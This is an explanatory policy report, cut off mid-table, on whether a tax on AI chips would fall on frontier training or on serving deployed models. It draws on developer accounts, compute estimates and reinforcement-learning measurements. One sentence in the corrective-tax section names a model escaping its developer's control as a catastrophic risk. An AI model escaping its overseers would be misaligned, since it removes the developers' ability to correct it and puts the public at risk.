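# Does a Tax on AI Chips Fall on Frontier Training or on the Use of Deployed Models?

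## What is a tax on AI chips, and what are the chips used for?

A tax on AI chips is an excise (a tax on one kind of good) that a government collects when a company makes or imports the processors used for AI. The industry calls these processors accelerators because they do the arithmetic of AI models, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions, far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the price of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, at $30,000.

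Collecting the tax this early in the supply chain is attractive because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies make them. In the United States, customs would collect most of the tax, since 90 per cent of advanced chips come from foreign factories, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026). Many of them probably cross the border inside finished machines. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* reports that the United States imports more than $235 billion a year of the large computers common in data centres, compared with about $67 billion of computer parts. A tax on loose chips alone would therefore miss a great deal.

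Legislators can set the tax as a fixed sum per chip or as a percentage of the price. On a $30,000 chip, a per-unit tax of $3,000 and a 10 per cent tax are equal. On a $10,000 chip, the per-unit tax is still $3,000, or 30 per cent of the price, while the percentage tax falls to $1,000. A per-unit tax therefore encourages buyers to choose fewer, more powerful chips, while a percentage tax leaves relative prices unchanged. However, a percentage tax is harder to apply when a company designs accelerators for its own data centres and never sells them, because the tax office would have to work out what they are worth.

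Under either method, the company pays the tax before it uses the chip, and the amount does not depend on what it uses the chip for.

### Training and inference

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is any computation that changes them. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word across a vast body of text. After "preheat the oven to 180", for instance, it should predict "degrees", and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the parameters. Post-training then makes the model useful to people. For example, developers might collect good replies to a request for a polite letter to a landlord, and adjust the parameters until the model's replies resemble them. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same problem many times, such as a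 homework equation. A program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make right answers more likely.

Inference is running a model to produce output. When someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, accelerators compute the reply piece by piece. Harder requests may need test-time compute, which is extra inference used on one task to get a better answer. If a user asks for a rail trip through five cities on a fixed budget, the model may write thousands of words working out and comparing several routes before it gives the user one.

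Inference can also be divided into customer serving and internal inference. Customer serving is inference for users outside the developer, whether or not they pay. Internal inference is for the developer's own use, such as generating training data or running AI agents that do research. The distinction matters because people who worry that a chip tax would hit useful deployment are generally thinking of customer serving. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are also inference, so some inference is part of training.

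Broadly the same hardware does all of this. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University survey of possible AI taxes, points out that developers need GPUs to train a model and again each time a user submits a query.

### Taxing a harm

A corrective tax is meant to change behaviour by charging the buyer for the harm that an activity does to others, whereas most taxes exist to raise money. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920, with factory smoke among his examples. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage to the neighbours, so the factory smokes more than it would if the owner bore the whole cost. Economists call that unpaid damage an externality. A tax on each unit of smoke, equal to the harm from one more unit, makes the owner pay for it. The owner may then burn less coal or switch to a cleaner fuel. If the owner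 raises prices instead, customers buy less and the factory produces less smoke.

The argument for treating frontier AI similarly starts with who profits and who is harmed. A company that trains a more capable model than anyone has yet built keeps the profits, but everyone bears the harm if the model helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the possible externalities of AI because developers do not account for it when they decide how to scale and release models. On this view, developers train larger models, and train them sooner, than they would if they bore the full cost. Large training runs need many accelerators, so a tax on accelerators makes the next run more expensive. Some developers would delay or shrink that run, and researchers would have longer to study existing models.

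Faivre and Cen also give a reason to tax early in the supply chain. A tax on use makes sense where the harm grows with use, but they think the tax should fall close to production where production itself causes harm that nobody can undo. A tax also has practical advantages. Officials can tax a measurable quantity without ruling on which models are acceptable, and the US Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure that is not open to most regulation.

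The comparison with smoke has two weaknesses, though. First, there is no obvious way to choose between a tax of $300 a chip and one of $30,000, because the probability of a catastrophe and the harm to expect from it are speculative, as Faivre and Cen accept. Second, the harm may not be proportional to the amount of whatever is taxed. A critic made this point in reply to *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that proposed a tax on training data. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the marginal harm of one, so a charge per litre of petrol treats them fairly. But the first company to reach a new level of AI capability creates a large risk, and later companies that train similar models add less. The same objection applies to chips, since under a flat tax per accelerator the leading company would pay too little and those behind it too much.

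For the dangers of very large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on excess profits, which take money from the biggest developers without taxing any particular training run.

### Who wants such a tax, and why

Few current proposals aim to slow frontier development, and fewer still would do so by taxing chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has only two entries under chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The aims it lists for AI taxes in general include raising revenue, making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking concentrated power, but not reducing the danger from frontier models.

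The political debate is mostly about jobs. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Congressman Casar (2026) proposes a levy based on both tokens (the small units of text in which AI companies bill their customers) and the computing power used to train and run models. He wants to slow job losses and fund a public employment programme, and he calls slower adoption by large companies "a feature as much as a bug". The economist Simon Johnson, quoted in a critical piece by the Cato Institute (2026), calls a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down ...". PYMNTS reports that the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants the revenue to go directly to ordinary people. All three would welcome slower adoption of AI in offices. Slowing adoption is a different goal from slowing the training of the next model, and a tax could achieve one without much of the other.

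Most of the bills and drafts in Congress would tax something other than chips. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would charge for "computational processing", but Leahey (2026) notes that it defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which is a quantity of data and a poor measure of how hard a chip worked. Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has circulated a draft excise on the gross receipts of data-centre services. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) attributes the draft's momentum to electricity bills, local opposition and the need for revenue. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a similar tax at 10 per cent, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

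Academic work also tends to focus on raising revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine compute taxes as a way to fund governments once wages shrink as a tax base, and they exclude the use of taxes to price existential risk in a footnote. They would reserve compute taxes for a distant stage in which AI systems absorb much of the economy's output, because such taxes would distort investment before then. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a tax on the number of operations each company computes, but prefer tradable permits. They intend either policy to promote efficiency and lower emissions.

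ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes the idea, reports that some prominent supporters expect a tax to slow AI and give workers and policymakers time to adjust. *Data Taxation* is a rarer case because it aimed to delay artificial general intelligence and reduce existential risk, but the tax it proposed was on training data. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is about slowing frontier development to reduce existential risk, yet it mentions taxes only in a list of possible mechanisms. Its preferred options include rules that separate training from serving customers by setting how developers divide their computing, for example at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research done in the open.

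Part of the explanation may be that the two goals conflict. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* notes that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. A tax that raises a lot of revenue probably leaves AI growing much as before. A finance minister and a safety campaigner could therefore both support a chip tax but want very different rates.

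### Two racks, one tax

Suppose a company installs two racks, each with 64 accelerators at $30,000 apiece. A 10 per cent chip tax adds $192,000 to the cost of each rack. One is used to train a model more capable than any before it, and the other runs a model that answers questions from people filling in insurance forms. If the danger lies in the training run, the tax on the first rack does what a corrective tax should, but the tax on the second makes a useful service more expensive without improving safety. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, raised a version of this objection in the report that PYMNTS summarises, saying that a higher price for all computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

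Another tax base might better distinguish racks used for frontier training from those running deployed models. Faivre and Cen compare three alternatives, focusing on the strain that data centres put on power and water supplies. Their comparison also applies to frontier risk, and the table adds the chip tax as a fourth row.

| What the government taxes | Reaches training? | Reaches customer serving? | Main gap |
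|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or other use of AI services | Very little | Yes | A developer's own training and research |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Yes | Yes | Companies that own their data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Yes | Yes | AI is hard to tell from other computing |
| Accelerators, at manufacture or import | Yes | Yes | Chips already installed, and computing abroad |

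A token tax would be a poor way to tax frontier training. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favours one for economic reasons and defines it as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. Training a model involves no sale, so most of the tax would come from the rack that processes insurance forms and hardly any from the rack used for training.

A tax on purchases of data-centre computing applies to both racks, but only if someone buys the computing. Large companies could avoid it by running their own data centres. Faivre and Cen propose taxing internal use too, which they think would work only as a per-unit charge because a company does not invoice itself. A chip tax closes much of this gap, since even a company with its own data centres has to obtain accelerators, but it still applies to both racks at the same rate. None of the four tax bases applies to training alone, and a tax that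 did would need some way of telling what each chip was doing.

### What "falls on" means

Whether a chip tax falls on training or on deployed models can be a question about money or about activity. The tax bill by use is the share of the revenue that companies pay on chips doing a given kind of work. The response by use is how much the tax reduces that kind of work. Neither is quite what economists mean by incidence, which is about who ends up poorer once prices have adjusted, such as the chip maker's shareholders or the chatbot's subscribers.

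Most of a chip tax can be charged on chips for one use even when the developer cuts back only on chips for another. In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to buy 100 chips, 40 for training and 60 for serving customers. The government then introduces a tax of $3,000 a chip, and the developer buys 90 instead, for a total tax bill of $270,000. If it keeps all 40 training chips, it cuts serving to 50, and serving accounts for 56 per cent of the bill and the whole reduction. If it keeps all 60 serving chips instead, it cuts training to 30. Serving then accounts for 67 per cent of the bill, although the whole reduction is in training.

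## How much AI computing goes to training and how much to serving users?

The share of a chip tax that falls on training depends on how many of the world's accelerators are used for training, and nobody publishes that number. Developers rarely say how they divide their chips, and cloud companies do not report what their customers run. The best evidence is one developer's accounts, some reported figures for another, and outside estimates of who has the chips. These suggest that roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing is frontier R&D compute, meaning all the computing that leading developers use for experiments, training runs and internal inference. Serving those developers' customers appears to take about the same share or less, and more than half of the total goes to neither use.

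### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed split comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the Claude developer filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion from January to June 2026, almost four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025. That figure covers specialised chips, data centres and power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate how the spending was divided.

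| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's accounts. The second row is cost of revenue, which for Anthropic is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying users. It is an upper limit on the cost of that computing, presumably because cost of revenue can include other expenses. The last two rows are the outlet's estimates. The outlet set an upper limit on the cost of free access and assigned the remainder to training, research and internal use, so the last row is a lower limit.

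Serving customers, including free users, took at most 34 per cent of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 66 per cent or more includes training but also Anthropic's own staff running Claude, which is hard to classify.

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, but the share of its computing that went to paying customers fell. Spending on serving them rose 2.3-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold and, on these estimates, accounted for about 71 per cent of the $6.6 billion increase. A developer with fast-growing sales can therefore still put most of its additional computing into R&D.

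The 27 per cent does not measure how much computing customers wanted. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded the computing it had available, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic runs that capacity as one shared pool and does not disclose the split between research and customers. With more chips, it might have given customers a larger share.

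The split may also have changed since June. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.86 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the first half, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. That total does not separate serving from research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing of 2 November, in which Anthropic attributes its quarterly loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The company turns to short-term deals when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, so serving customers may well have taken a larger share of its compute in the third quarter than in the first half.

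Those deals also make spending a poor guide to the number of chips. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) quotes the filing as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. If it costs twice as much per chip, the $5.0 billion that made up 51 per cent of the quarter's bill paid for only 34 per cent of the chips. If Anthropic rented those chips mainly for customers, a split in dollars would overstate serving's share of the chips. A chip tax would not be distorted in this way, because it depends on what the chip cost when it was made or imported, not on what someone later pays to rent it. The distortion may fade, since Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated data centres.

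### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. In 2025, the latest year for which a split is available, it divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing AI developers have. Epoch AI bases this split on reported figures. The R&D half cost about $8 billion, according to the institute's methodology, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The other half served around a billion users.

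R&D's share of computing has fallen at OpenAI and risen at Anthropic. It went from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025 at OpenAI, and from about 51 per cent to at least 66 per cent over the year to mid-2026 at Anthropic. These periods overlap only in part, so the two companies may not have diverged as much as the figures suggest. Even so, it would be risky to assume that either trend holds across the industry.

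The two splits also differ in how they cover computing at cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own clouds, and Anthropic pays for the computing, so its accounts include it. Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not pay for those chips, and Epoch AI thinks its figures for OpenAI probably leave them out. Microsoft may have used as many as a quarter of the number of chips in OpenAI's own fleet, which was split evenly between R&D and serving users. Since Microsoft's chips all served users, including them cuts the R&D share from 50 per cent to as little as 40 per cent. The chip tax also applies to Microsoft's chips, so the lower figure may be better for estimating the tax bill.

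The evidence for Google is much weaker. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, a category that is mainly shared AI research but also includes items such as legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI tentatively infers that Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, used the equivalent of about 1 million H100s for R&D at the end of the year, out of an estimated 1.58 million for all its work, including serving users. R&D would then be about 63 per cent of the total, close to Anthropic's share, but this figure depends on a guess about how much of the research budget paid for computing.

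SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 per cent of all Google's computing capacity. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of DeepMind's work, including training, is 46 per cent. If both are right, DeepMind used only about an eighth of its chips to serve users. That seems low for a company that runs a popular chatbot and puts AI answers in its search results, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

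### Experiments and final training runs

Less than half of R&D compute goes into the large training runs that produce new models. Before such a run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out what works. It might train two copies of a small model, one with more mathematics textbooks in its data, and compare how well they solve problems. It then uses the better mix of data to train the model it releases.

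Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it has seen the same pattern at other developers. If the pattern continued, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and less than a third of Anthropic's in early 2026.

Most of the tax a developer pays on its R&D chips would fall on the experiments before a large training run, and only a small part on the final run itself. This matters if the tax is meant to delay the next large run. More expensive experiments might still slow progress, because a developer that can test fewer ideas will probably find good ones more slowly.

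### Who has the world's AI computing

Anthropic's and OpenAI's splits apply only to their own chips, so we also need to know how many chips the leading developers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concludes that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's September estimates for each of the five appear below in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their computing speed relative to one H100.

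| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet, and an estimated share of it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure from a rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet, and an estimated share of it |
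| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that power among Nvidia's chip models according to what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for a delay before the chips were running. It then divides each portion by the power that one installed chip needs to estimate the number of chips. For example, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 of them. Newer chips count for more because they are faster, so one GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

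Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from its spending. It took the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud computing in 2025, worked out the rate of spending at the end of the year, and divided that rate by the cost of renting a chip. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electricity. The two methods are largely separate, so their agreement is a good reason to trust the estimate.

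The estimate for Anthropic has weaker support. The power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and a competitor may not be a neutral source. Epoch AI multiplies the power by the efficiency of Anthropic's mix of chips, about half of which is Amazon's Trainium2, and allows for more error than it does for OpenAI. Spending also supports the estimate less well than it did for OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which is 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, yet it supposedly had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power.

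The Wall Street Journal, quoted on the blog thezvi, saw a draft of the prospectus and reported a higher figure of $7.3 billion, but that raises the ratio only to 45 per cent. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper, but neither explanation rules out an error in the memo.

At Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI laboratory's computing from the rest of the company's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, of which 69 per cent were running. Google's finance chief has said that its cloud business uses around half of the company's machine-learning compute. That half includes computing for businesses that pay for Google's Gemini models, so some of it counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent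 of the whole. For Meta, it assumes that the laboratory used about half of the chips, within a range from a third to four-fifths that it describes as rough and "vibe-sy".

The world total is uncertain too, because buyers need time to install chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the operational total and the Google and Meta laboratories for roughly 15 per cent, or 35 to 45 per cent for all five.

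The September medians total 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million, so they fit that range. They are 51 per cent of 12 million, although longer delays would also reduce the number of chips that Google and Meta had running. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add as much as 5 percentage points. "Under half" is therefore likely but not certain.

### What the other chips do

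Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but it suggests that smaller developers of language models use some of it, as do companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For example, the American company Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra. Other chips generate images and sound, control robots or support research in biology.

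Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, are another large use of AI computing. When someone opens Instagram, a model estimates which posts will hold their attention and puts those first. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so even a small improvement in these estimates can pay for a lot of chips. Industry commentators estimated in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs, though Epoch AI notes that they said this in passing on a podcast. Epoch's own median estimates imply that Meta has about 0.8 million H100-equivalents outside its AI laboratory, or 5 per cent of a world total of 16 million.

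Some of these chips train models rather than serve users. Meta trains its recommenders on thousands of GPUs, and smaller developers train their own language models. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi. A tax on every accelerator would also fall on training a model to rank videos, which is not the kind of training that supporters of a tax on frontier development have in mind.

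### The tax bill by use

Frontier R&D's share of the tax base is roughly the leading developers' share of the world's computing multiplied by the fraction of their computing that they use for R&D. If they have 35 to 45 per cent of the world's computing, frontier R&D makes up 23 to 30 per cent of the tax base if they all divide their computing as Anthropic did in early 2026, and about 18 to 23 per cent if they all divide it as OpenAI did in 2025.

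| Use of the chips | At Anthropic's 2026 split | At OpenAI's 2025 split |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier R&D compute | 23–30% | 18–23% |
| Customer serving by the same developers | 12–15% | 18–23% |
| Everything else | 55–65% | 55–65% |

If a uniform tax raised $10 billion, roughly $2 billion to $3 billion of it would come from chips used for frontier R&D. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies would at first pay much of the tax on those chips, then try to recover it through higher rents.

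For the chips that existed at the end of 2025, one-fifth is a better guess than one-quarter, unless DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used much more of their computing for R&D than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's chip count is for the end of 2025, but Anthropic's 66 per cent is for the following six months. OpenAI's even split is from 2025, and Anthropic's own R&D share was only about 51 per cent in the first half of that year.

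The tax would apply only to new chips, however, not to those already in data centres, and this raises the estimate. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled. If all five developers grew as fast as OpenAI and ended the year with 40 of every 100 chips in the world, they had 10 of the 33 that existed a year earlier and received 30 of the 67 new ones, or 45 per cent. At Anthropic's split, frontier R&D would take 30 per cent of the new chips, compared with 26 per cent of the stock. If the five developers instead ended the year with 45 of every 100 chips, frontier R&D would take 33 per cent of the new ones.

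After these adjustments, the range is from a little under one-fifth to one-third. Final training runs would make up less than half of that, so they would probably account for no more than a sixth of the tax bill.

The design of the tax could change the result further, because H100-equivalents measure computing speed, not the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with the combined computing power of 470,000 H100s. About 186,000 GB200s would supply the same computing power. A tax of $3,000 per chip would cost $2.1 billion on the Trainium2 chips and about $560 million on the GB200s. A per-chip tax on a given amount of training would therefore depend heavily on which chips the developer used. A tax set as a percentage of the price would reduce that difference if the slower chips were also cheaper.

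The estimates above cover the whole world, but a US tax would reach only chips made in or imported into the United States. Several of the largest sites that frontier developers use are there, including Anthropic's in Indiana and SpaceXAI's in Memphis, so frontier R&D would probably be a larger share of a US tax base than of a global one. The difference is hard to estimate.

Finally, a company pays the tax on a chip once but can use the chip for years. Anthropic runs its computing as one pool, so a chip that trains a model this month may answer customers' questions the next. The split between training and serving users in a single half-year can only approximate what a chip will do over its life, and a developer can change that split after paying the tax.

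### Forecasts for inference and training

Forecasts from two consultancies, Deloitte and McKinsey, appear to contradict these estimates and each other. Deloitte puts inference at two-thirds of AI compute in 2026. McKinsey expects inference to overtake training only by 2030, which implies that training is still ahead in 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if the firms define inference differently or count different chips.

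Either forecast could be consistent with Anthropic's accounts, because the frontier developers have only part of the world's computing. If they have 40 per cent, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and divide it as Anthropic does, then frontier R&D is about 26 per cent of world compute, frontier customer serving about 14 per cent, and everything else 60 per cent. The table shows how much of that 60 per cent would have to be inference or training for each forecast to fit. The amount depends on how much of the developers' R&D is inference, such as models generating training data or attempting problems during reinforcement learning.

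| Forecast for 2026 | If all frontier R&D counts as training | If half of it counts as inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte: two-thirds of compute is inference | 88% of other chips do inference | 67% of other chips do inference |
| McKinsey: training is still at least half | 39% of other chips do training | 61% of other chips do training |

Any of these combinations could be right. Deloitte's figure is easier to believe if internal inference counts as inference, and McKinsey's if it counts as training. The forecasts could also differ over which chips to count, such as those that run recommenders. Both forecasts are consultancies' estimates, and the most important unknown is how the other 60 per cent of chips are used, which Epoch AI does not try to break down.

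Deloitte's forecast that inference makes up two-thirds of compute may count inference that AI companies run internally as well as inference that serves customers. So even if the forecast is right, it doesn't follow that two-thirds of a chip tax falls on useful deployment.

Frontier developers' share of all AI computing may change faster than the split between training and inference. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half of that cost falls before 2031, according to Sacra. In May, Epoch AI considered a simple case in which the two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share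 doubles to 40 per cent in about two and a half years.

If both companies had Anthropic's split, their R&D would then take 26 per cent of the world's computing, up from 13 per cent at the start. With OpenAI's split, the share would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers use most of the world's computing, their own can grow only as fast as the total.

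## Where does training end and inference begin?

A tax on training alone would face the same ambiguity as Deloitte's and McKinsey's forecasts, and the way work was classified would affect how much tax a company owed. Pretraining is clearly training and a chatbot's reply to a customer is clearly inference, but a tax inspector could reasonably classify a lot of other work as either.

### One reinforcement-learning update

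Reinforcement learning shows the difficulty best. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each update into four phases. For a model that is learning school mathematics, they would go as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, give 8 to 16 attempts per problem as typical. One attempt can run from a few hundred tokens to 96,000.
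2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the same problem, then changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The system copies the new parameters to the chips that write the attempts, and the next batch begins.

Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method, weights each attempt in the third phase by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem even though the developer has paid for eight attempts.

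Only the third phase changes any parameters. The first phase is inference, and it often runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers. It is usually the most expensive phase because the model writes each attempt one token at a time, whereas the training software can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. A few very long attempts can also hold up a whole batch while other chips sit idle.

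Several teams have measured how much of an update is spent writing attempts. Qin and colleagues timed production workloads at Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. *History Rhymes* (2025) gives figures for a mathematics model and a coding model, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives them for a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese. Gholipour and colleagues ran their own tests and surveyed earlier ones.

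| Source | What the model was learning from | Time spent writing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 workload | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B workload | 63% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Larger model, long second stage | 87% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Larger model, brief first stage | 23% |
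| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter, production-style replies | 49% |

The length of the attempts explains much of the spread. In *History Rhymes* the share was above 95 per cent when the limit on an attempt was 32,000 tokens or more. Frontier developers do not publish their shares, but these are probably towards the top of this range, because the developers want models that can work on a task for hours.

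Some developers run training and inference on separate chips, so the share of each can be measured by counting chips instead of time. Reflection, which makes open-weight models, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning on its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs did inference for each one that did training, so inference took 80 to 84 per cent of the chips. Pretraining had taken 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, less than half as much chip time as the reinforcement learning. If both stages used similar chips, inference, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, accounted for 55 to 58 per cent of the chip time in these two stages of Beam's training.

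Idle chips complicate the count. For the larger model in *Olmo 3* (2025), 20 groups of chips generated attempts and 8 updated parameters, but the 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting for attempts to arrive. After adjusting for such waiting, *Olmo 3* estimates that inference used about 5 times as much compute as training for this model and 14 times as much for a smaller one. The calculation that gives 14 for the smaller model would give 10 for the larger, so the 5 may be too low. An inspector would also have to decide whether to count the time chips spend waiting to train as training.

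### Three tests for an inspector

An inspector could classify work by whether the chip is changing a model's parameters (an operation test), whether the work helps to make or improve a model (a purpose test), or whether somebody outside the developer receives the output (a customer test). Attempts in reinforcement learning are inference under the operation test, training under the purpose test, and internal use under the customer test. A tax on training would therefore miss most of reinforcement learning under the operation test and include it under the other two.

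Synthetic data is text that a model writes so that a developer can train on it. A developer might have a model write a million worked solutions to chemistry problems, discard those with wrong answers and train a new model on the rest. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this work inference-during-training and distinguishes it from inference-at-deployment, which in effect applies a purpose test. The customer test also treats the work as internal, unless the developer buys the solutions from another company. That company's chips are then serving a customer, although they do the same work. A developer could therefore get around a customer test by moving the job to a supplier, perhaps one it owns.

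The purpose of text can also change after a model has written it. A company might answer a customer's question in March and train on the conversation in June. An inspector who visited in March would have recorded the chip time used for that answer as ordinary customer use.

Distillation means training one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of another. The large model writes answers, which is inference, and the small model learns to imitate them, which is training. If the small model's developer buys the answers through an ordinary account, the large model's owner sees a paying customer and may not know what the answers are for. The small model's learning is training under the operation and purpose tests and internal under the customer test, so a tax on training would apply to it under any of the three. Yet the aim is often to make a known capability cheaper for users, and Epoch AI's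 *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) names distillation as one reason the cost of a given capability falls so fast.

Evaluations run a model on test questions, so they are inference by operation, but their purpose varies. A developer may test a half-trained model to decide whether to continue the run, which is part of training, or test a finished one to find out whether it would help somebody make a weapon, which is closer to a safety inspection. The same results can serve both purposes. Under the customer test, the same evaluation is also classified differently depending on whether the developer's staff or an outside institute asks the questions.

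AI agents that do research inside a laboratory are even harder to classify. An agent may read papers, write code, start a small training run and study the result. The operation test splits this job between training and inference, because only the training run changes parameters. The purpose test requires the inspector to know what the agent was working on, since the same agent could improve a training method and then repair the billing system. The customer test is simpler, but it treats both tasks as internal and so puts ordinary office work in the same class as frontier research.

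The table applies each test to a tax that covers only what is classified as training or, for the customer test, as internal use. The table also includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, often at a customer's request.

| Work | Operation | Purpose | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed |
| Synthetic data written in-house | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed |
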